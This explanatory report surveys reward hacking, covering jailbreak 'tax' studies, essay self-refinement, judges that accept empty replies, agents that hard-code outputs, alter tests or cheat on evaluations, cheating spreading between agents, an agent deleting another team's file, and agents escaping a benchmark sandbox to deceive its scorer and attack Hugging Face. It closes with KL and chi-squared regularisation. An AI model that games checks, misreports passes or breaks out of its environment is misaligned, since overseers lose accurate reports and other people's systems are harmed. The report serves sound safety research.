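Some of the problems come from the test requests, before any search begins. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering would clearly break the rules for one request and clearly would not for two others. The remaining seven were borderline. Correctly confirming that the model complied with one of the permitted requests therefore provides no evidence about safety.

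### Whether the content is any use

A person's judgment can also be a proxy. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model had complied, and could count an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. That is a sensible way to test whether a model's refusals hold, but it doesn't measure what a user could do with the answer.

Souly and colleagues suspected that the methods that best overcome refusals also make answers worse. They could not test this on ordinary models, where a low score might mean either unwillingness or inability, so they tested 37 methods in two settings where unwillingness was not an issue. They applied the methods to 313 forbidden requests given to Dolphin, a model trained without the usual refusals, and to 171 harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both settings, the methods that most reduced refusals in ordinary models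 tended to lower the quality of the answers.

The first experiment still relied on a judge to score the content. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse biology or mathematics, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

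$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before refusal training} - \text{accuracy of the answers obtained}}{\text{accuracy before refusal training}}.$$

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so the tax is separate from the success rate. A method that gets answers to 99% of questions with a 90% tax recovers about a tenth of the unrestricted model's correct answers, while one that gets answers to half the questions with no tax recovers half.

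The loss of accuracy varied widely by method. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging method removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%, while others removed almost none. Countermanding the instruction to refuse also removed none, so the refusal instruction itself did not cause the losses. Across methods, there was no clear relation between success rate and accuracy loss, so ranking methods by success rate is a poor guide to which one gets the most useful answers.

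The method that reduced accuracy most in the mathematics test was among the most effective in Souly and colleagues' evaluation, where its answers scored highly for being specific and convincing. A judge may not notice when such an answer is wrong. Rewording may also damage mathematics problems more than open-ended requests, since changing one number changes the answer. The two results are compatible, but the mathematics test is better evidence about correctness.

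Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax was generally about the same for the larger ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the tax did differ among newer models. They ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models at Anthropic, using five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined user might.

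Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning. The average loss in percentage points also fell, from 20.4 to 7.1, so Opus's higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. Smaller models often failed to understand a disguised request, whereas the stronger ones could usually decipher and answer it.

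The studies used different model families, jailbreaks and questions, so capability may not be the only reason their results differ. The Llama comparison also covered three sizes from one generation, while the Claude models spanned several releases and the strongest had extra time to reason. The later study is the better guide to current models, though it covers only one developer's models.

In a test on one model and one set of questions, prompts optimised further against a safety filter reduced the model's accuracy no more than less optimised prompts did. This is evidence that the proxy and the outcome do not inevitably diverge.

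Jailbreaks still reduced performance on some kinds of work. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. A small loss on exam questions may therefore understate the loss on longer work, where an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

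All of these usefulness tests measure how much of a model's ability remains, not how much the answer helps somebody. Zhu and colleagues used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. That made the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means a model could get a perfect score without giving anyone an ability they lacked.

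## The same failure in self-editing, answer checking and agent tasks

A search can diverge from the intended outcome even without an attacker or a trained reward model. The same loop occurs when a model revises its own draft, a developer samples programs until one passes the tests, or an agent works until a checker marks its task complete.

| Loop | What proposes | Proxy | What the loop keeps | Outcome |
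|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay editing | A model rewriting an essay | Scores from the same model acting as judge | Every rewrite | Human ratings |
| Program sampling | A model writing independent attempts | Basic unit tests | The first program that passes | A much larger set of tests |
| Training against a judge | A model in reinforcement learning | A judge comparing each reply with a reference answer | Parameter changes that favour accepted replies | Whether the reply contains an answer |
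| Legal training | A model in reinforcement learning | Citations, legal terms and length | Parameter changes that favour high scores | Correct yes-or-no answers |
| Agent tasks | An agent acting in a computer environment | An automatic check of the result | The result of the run | An audit of what the agent did |
| Tuning an agent's instructions | A model rewriting the instructions | Task scores on a small batch | Rewrites that beat the current version | Success on new tasks |

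### Revising an essay for a judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve 23 college application essays. One copy of the model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style and suggested changes. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three people graded each version using the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same run.

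With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human ratings levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few. Pan and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking. This report uses the term more narrowly, because a gap can open while the essays are still improving.

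This loop kept every rewrite, good or bad, so the selection of lucky errors described earlier can't explain the gap. Instead, the pressure came through the judge's feedback, which the author followed in each rewrite before the judge graded it.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. But when another copy graded each essay without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to human scores. GPT-3.5 could evidently grade these essays about as people did, and overrated them only inside the loop.

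The shared conversation seems to matter more. The gap was clear when author and judge received the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they received different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, but 23 essays per setting could easily be too few to detect a modest one.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human ratings of its essays rose towards the end. Both models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models fail in this way. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes a broader pattern in which models and their evaluators adapt to each other and often end up with the same blind spots. The essay experiment only partly fits this pattern, because a fresh copy of the judge did not have the blind spot.

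### Sampling until a program passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a loop in which a model writes programs until one passes unit tests. The proxy was passing the basic tests from two coding benchmarks, and the outcome was passing much more extensive tests. For most models, they generated 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on the other.

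As with the yes-or-no judges discussed earlier, false positives limit what more sampling can achieve, including how far it can help a weak model catch up with a strong one. Suppose the strong model solves 90% of tasks on its first try, while only 85% of the weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct. Even with unlimited tries, the weak model cannot match the strong one. Stroebl et al. found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. Weaker models produced more false positives, mostly on a subset of tasks with poor tests.

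The loop stops once it accepts a program, so extra tries affect only tasks that have no accepted program yet. The number of correct programs therefore levels off rather than falling. The outcome gets worse only if a wrong program is worse than none, for example because a company uses it.

Let a correct program be worth 1 and a wrong one cost $c$. If a share $p$ of the programs accepted late in the search are correct, each of them is worth on average

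$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. If a bug costs as much as a working program is worth, more than half of the late acceptances must be correct. If it costs four times as much, more than 80% must be.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, and the extra tries produce 20 more accepted programs, of which 10 are correct.

| Tries per task | Correct | Wrong | Value if bugs cost 0 | Value if bugs cost 1 | Value if bugs cost 4 |
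|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | 45 |
| Up to 100 | 67 | 13 | 67 | 54 | 15 |

Stroebl and colleagues tried penalties for bugs from 0 to 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of tries was often below 10, even though they did not penalize computation, and for some weak models it was zero. A better model or better tests would change these numbers, which come from 2024 models, but not the inequality.

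The choice of outcome measure also matters. If the researchers had used the basic tests both to select programs and to evaluate them, every accepted program would have counted as correct, and they would have found no gap.

### Judges that accept replies with no content

When a program can't check an answer, developers often have a judge model compare it with a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how a collapsed training run revealed a weakness in this method. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

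The researchers then gave ten such replies, some only a punctuation mark, to several judges. None of the replies contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama3-70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 about 1%.

For training, the average acceptance rate matters less than the rate for the reply that the judge accepts most often, because the optimiser will favour that reply. The highest rate for a single reply was 70% with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and 4% with Claude 4. If a model's honest attempts pass 40% of the time, an empty reply that passes 70% of the time gets more reward, and one that passes 4% of the time gets much less. But on questions so hard that honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, even the 4% reply gets more reward. A model could in principle learn to give empty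 replies only to hard questions, which would be harder to notice than if it gave them to every question.

Zhao and colleagues also trained more resistant judges. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. On the same questions, the new judges accepted each of the ten replies at most 0.2% of the time, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders. On another dataset, however, the larger judge accepted a single punctuation mark 5% of the time. The training also targeted only one kind of empty reply, so it doesn't guarantee that the judges will resist other kinds that a long optimisation might find.

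### Training a model to sound like a lawyer

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the outcome stayed close to zero. The outcome, called the true reward, was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Yet on 320 new questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. The reported rates explain how accuracy could fall while the true reward stayed flat.

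| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | +0.10 |
| After training | 7.2% | 3.7% | 89.1% | +0.03 |

The model had been right only slightly more often than it was wrong, so its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out in the average score. That average therefore barely moved when the model stopped answering. A user who wanted answers would call this a collapse, but one who considered a wrong answer as bad as a right answer was good would see only a small loss.

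The token limit may explain some of the missing answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the software cut every reply off at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded extra words up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit, so replies grew to the limit and many presumably lost their answers. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a learned habit of not answering. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to tell them apart.

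Unlike in the reward-model experiments, accuracy did not rise before it fell. In a separate check on 84 questions, it had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of the 476 training steps. This is unsurprising, because the proxy had little connection with correctness from the start. A bare correct answer scored about −1.1, while the longer replies averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. The study therefore shows what happens when a developer rewards the wrong thing, but it is weaker evidence that a good proxy fails when optimized heavily. It also used only one model and one training run.

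### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent is a model that acts in an environment, for instance by running commands and editing files. Developers often score agents with automatic tests. Suppose the task is to repair a program and the test checks five inputs. An agent can pass by fixing the fault, by hard-coding the five expected outputs, or by altering the test. All three get the same score, but only the first produces a working program.

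An agent can also look up the solution. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves an evaluation task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If an agent cheats, passing the test may show only that it found a way around the task.

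Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured both the proxy and the outcome by running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and auditing the record of every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

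Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. In its tests, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate among the 20 models was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

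The ranking near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than fooling a scorer. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. It reached its goal by crossing a boundary, so the rates do not measure the difference between passed and solved tasks.

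As with judge errors, even a low cheating rate can produce a large share of the passes when real successes are rare. If an agent solves a task honestly in 1% of runs and passes by cheating in another 4%, then 80% of its passes are false. If it cheated in only 0.8% of runs, 44% of its passes would still be false.

Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. In another experiment, 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A search that builds on a shared record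 of earlier attempts may therefore need to remove cheats from the record as well as refuse them credit.

These counts depend on human readers or judge models recognising cheats, and both miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on either by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, but it doesn't cover any others an agent may find.

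### An optimiser that accepted no change

*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a search in which the proxy did not diverge from the outcome. They kept a 7-billion-parameter model fixed and optimised its harness, the text that tells an agent its role, strategy, output format and rules for checking its own progress. An optimiser proposed a new version of one part, ran the old and new versions on a few tasks, and kept the new one if it scored better.

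The researchers used two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks and an exact check determines whether it succeeded. In WebShop, it buys a product and receives a score for how well the product matches the request. The researchers considered this score easier to game. On WebShop, the optimiser accepted no change to any part, even when it spent its whole budget on the self-checking rules.

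On ALFWorld, new self-checking rules raised success on unseen tasks from 64.2% to 76.1%. The rules were sensible ones, such as not repeating an action that had just failed. This was the largest gain among the four parts of the harness, so luck probably inflated it. A rerun with twice the budget reached 72.4%. Scores also varied noticeably by chance. When the optimiser divided its budget among all four parts, it accepted no changes, yet the unchanged harness scored 65.7% when measured again.

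Nguyen and colleagues see the WebShop result as a counterpoint to worries about gameable rewards, since the optimiser left the harness unchanged instead of exploiting the score. The test, with a budget of at most 64 agent runs, was too small to give this view much support. The score also never rose, so the test couldn't show whether a rising score would diverge from the outcome. They also evaluated the WebShop harnesses with the same score that the optimiser used, so an exploit that raised it would have looked like an improvement.

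### Why some loops diverge

The proxy score and the outcome can diverge in a loop only if some candidate scores better than its outcome warrants and the search can reach that candidate. A formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a search against one can't find a false proof that passes, provided the formal statement expresses what the searcher meant. But wrong programs can pass basic unit tests, and the legal proxy gave longer replies higher scores whether or not they contained an answer.

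Search length affects whether the optimiser reaches such a candidate, but the number of candidates is a poor guide on its own. The legal model needed thousands of scored answers to learn what the proxy rewarded. In the essay task, the judge's scores diverged from human ratings within five rewrites, because its written feedback specified what to change. A search with detailed feedback can therefore go wrong much sooner than one that receives only a score, so the 64 runs on WebShop can't be called safe just because they were few.

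A model that writes essays can raise its score only through the essay, but an agent may also be able to reach the scorer itself. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them had exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

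Whether the outcome levels off or falls depends largely on whether a mistake on one task affects later ones. Program sampling stops at the first program that passes the check, so a false positive spoils only that task's result. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes every later answer, which is how a phrase that fooled a judge on some questions could replace the model's reasoning on all of them.

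## Regularisation toward a reference policy

A flaw in the proxy can come to dominate a model's behaviour only if training lets the model drift toward exploiting it. The most common remedy is to keep maximising the proxy but add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, on which the proxy was a fair guide. This is a form of regularisation, the general name for terms that discourage extreme solutions in optimisation.

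### The KL-penalised objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty is usually proportional to KL divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the objective for each prompt as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy score of answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. In practice, training software usually spreads the penalty over the tokens of an answer and adds the reward model's score at the end.

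The best policy has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the objective unchanged, so $r(y) - \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes this as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward answers. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

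Suppose a model can reply to a question with a bare answer (proxy score 0, outcome 0), an answer with an explanation (proxy score 1, outcome 1), or flattery with no answer (proxy score 3, outcome −1).

| β | Bare answer | Explained answer | Flattery | Average proxy | Average outcome | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
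| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | −0.15 | 1.97 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 2.97 | −0.97 | 4.48 |

The outcome peaks at about 0.48, near β = 1.3. At β = 0.5 it has already fallen below its starting value, so the search ends in reward hacking despite the penalty. The penalty limits how much the policy can flatter, but the proxy still rewards flattery as much as before, and someone still has to choose β without seeing the outcome column.

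With a yes-or-no judge as the proxy, the exact solution preserves the judge's precision on each prompt but cannot improve it. Suppose the judge accepts a right answer that the reference policy gives 30% of the time and a wrong one that it gives 10% of the time. Both score 1, so the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong at every β. Without the penalty, a policy that always gave the wrong answer would score as well as one that always gave the right one.

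Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for training against an automatic checker. No correction that uses only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without risking the loss of right ones. The same training record would also fit a case in which the right and wrong accepted answers were swapped, so a correction that helps in one case would do harm in the other. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the verdicts, so the limit applies to it too. Real training can also do worse than the exact solution because answers share the model's parameters. An update that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour wrong accepted answers even more.

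### Early stopping under another name

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the KL penalty to zero in the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier. In a separate comparison, they varied the penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at any given KL divergence from the reference policy was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping the training run.

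An idealised version of training shows why the penalty and early stopping might be equivalent. Suppose each step multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{0.1\,r(y)}$ and rescales the total to 1. Without any penalty, the policy exactly matches the β = 1 row of the table after 10 steps and the β = 0.5 row after 20. Choosing β is then equivalent to choosing when to stop. Real training algorithms follow this path only roughly.

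Penalised policies scored higher on the proxy than unpenalised ones at the same KL divergence but showed no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao et al. warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm also limited how far each update could move from a recent version of the policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

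Newer experiments make the penalty look more useful, at least when the proxy is easy to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models with and without the penalty. The table gives the share of comparisons won against reference answers for general instructions, and accuracy for school mathematics.

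| Task and training signal | Parameters | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
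| Mathematics, judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty's effect is clearest in the larger model trained against a judge. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. When a fixed rule compared the final answer with the correct one, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

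The instruction results are evidence against the penalty being strictly equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann and his co-authors used the win rate on training prompts to decide when to stop those runs early, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. But they did not compare policies at equal KL divergence there, and GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training preferences and the final judgements.

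Ackermann and colleagues also tested a penalty whose reference is periodically reset to the current policy. In the exact solution, resetting is equivalent to lowering β, because two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In a summarisation task, however, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. The path that training takes must therefore matter as well as the objective. They attribute the gain to long training between resets, which moves the policy away from sharp peaks in the proxy, where small changes to an answer change its score a lot. Gradient regularisation, in the last column of the table, penalises such sharpness directly and needs no reference policy, but it would not help with a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

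Developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models trained on rule-based rewards without one, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not repair the proxy. That fits the results above, since the penalty helps most when the proxy is bad and nobody can replace it.

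### Extreme scores at almost no KL cost

A KL penalty is meant to discourage extreme behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that it can fail when the scores have a heavy tail. A policy can then behave like the reference policy almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous score.

Suppose an answer from the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1. Answers above $t$ then score $1.5t$ on average. A new policy raises the total probability of these answers to $10/t$ and otherwise copies the reference policy.

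| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

The gain stays at 15 while the KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks toward zero. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

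Kwa and colleagues establish the general pattern in four theorems.

- For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some other distribution has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes.
- If the distribution is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average.
- The first result carries over to language models, because a model writes by appending tokens and the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore raise the probability of exactly the texts that score above a threshold.
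- If outcome and error are both light-tailed and independent, and the outcome has no upper limit, the outcome of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Together, the first three theorems imply that a policy can earn an unlimited proxy score while its outcome is neither better nor worse than the reference policy's, provided the outcome is light-tailed. The fourth theorem covers the optimistic case, in which outcome and error are independent and normal with variance 1. Under a penalty of β, the search then raises each by 1/β on average. Weakening the penalty improves the outcome and widens the gap between proxy and outcome by the same amount, so the penalty affects the size of the gains but not how they divide between outcome and error.

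The theorems for heavy tails show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that it samples, and in the first row of the table a searcher would need about a billion draws from the reference policy to see one of the answers these policies rely on. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case the outcome might still improve. A bounded proxy also rules the problem out, but clipping scores can hide important differences when real outcomes have heavy tails. For example, if a trading program's reward is clipped, a very large loss is penalised no more than a loss at the clipping limit.

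To find out whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, they tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling alone to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked close to normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring texts found none whose extra score came close to offsetting its KL penalty.

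These results make the heavy-tail failure unlikely for those two models. They are weaker evidence about reward models in general, since a sample of 30,000 gives little information about events with a probability of one in a billion. Even with light tails, the penalty can still fail when errors depend on the outcome, as in the flattery example, where the proxy never exceeds 3 but a weak KL penalty still leads to reward hacking.

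### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence is lenient toward rare answers because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 2.3 and the chi-squared divergence is 9. If the reference policy gave that answer one time in a million, the KL divergence is six times as large, at 13.8, while the chi-squared divergence is almost a million. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 10 million to a billion as the KL divergence approaches zero.

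A chi-squared penalty also changes the form of the best policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives the solution for a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence:

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reference probability now grows in proportion to the score above a cut-off, instead of exponentially. In the example with three replies, the best policy of this kind explains its answer 93% of the time and flatters 7% of the time, for an average outcome of 0.86. The best KL-penalised policy flatters about as often, but it still gives a bare answer 39% of the time, so its outcome is only 0.48.

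The advantage depends on the bad reply being rare under the reference policy. If flattery had been common and explanations rare, the chi-squared penalty would have held back the explanations.

The same paper uses the formula to select among sampled answers, as an alternative to best-of-n. In best-of-n, drawing more candidates means optimising harder. With the formula, β sets the strength of selection separately, and extra candidates only bring the result closer to the intended distribution.

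### Correlated proxies and a lower bound

The case for chi-squared divergence rests on more than examples. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan connect it to a quantity that a developer might estimate, the correlation between proxy and outcome under the reference policy. They call a proxy "r-correlated" if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}-\tilde{J}_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\cdot\frac{R-J_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma_{R}}\right] = r > 0,$$

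where $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy, $R$ the true reward, and $\tilde{J}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $J_{\mathrm{ref}}$ their averages under the reference policy. The σ's are their standard deviations there. The definition puts no limit on how wrong the proxy may be where the reference policy never goes. Their formal test for reward hacking is then whether a policy optimised for such a proxy has $J(\pi,R) < J_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the threshold used throughout for the term.

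Let $m$ be the policy's gain in average proxy score, in the proxy's standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. A policy at chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ from the reference can raise the remainder's mean by at most the remainder's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

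If the right-hand side is positive, reward hacking cannot have occurred. Better proxies allow a larger bound, despite the $1/r$ in front. The largest value it can take is $0.15\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at r = 0.3 and $0.63\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at r = 0.9. (The paper's wording reverses this relation in two places, but its proof has it right.) The bound covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. It can certify an improvement, but it may stay at or below zero even when a better policy exists.

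The choice of divergence matters for agents. A penalty on actions compares what two policies do in the same situation, while a penalty on states and actions also compares how often they reach each situation. Suppose an agent leaves a safe room with probability 0.1% per step and can never return. Doubling that probability adds less than 0.0004 nats per step to the penalty on actions, but it raises the chance that the agent has left after 700 steps from 50% to 75%. Laidlaw et al. prove that, because small changes like this accumulate, no penalty in a broad class based only on actions can guarantee an improvement.

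The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model writes one answer to one prompt, because the prompt is the only situation and the model does not influence it. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

Laidlaw and his co-authors tested both kinds in five environments. Three were the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and a simulated diabetes patient whose proxy counted the price of insulin rather than the patient's health. The fourth was a small grid world where a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered. The fifth was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained against a proxy with 70 million parameters and evaluated by a reward model with 8 billion. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with the best penalty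 strength for each method.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
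| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. The glucose results best support the argument about states. Penalties on actions left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did, because small changes from the usual doses led to very different blood sugar over time. Penalties on both states and actions achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

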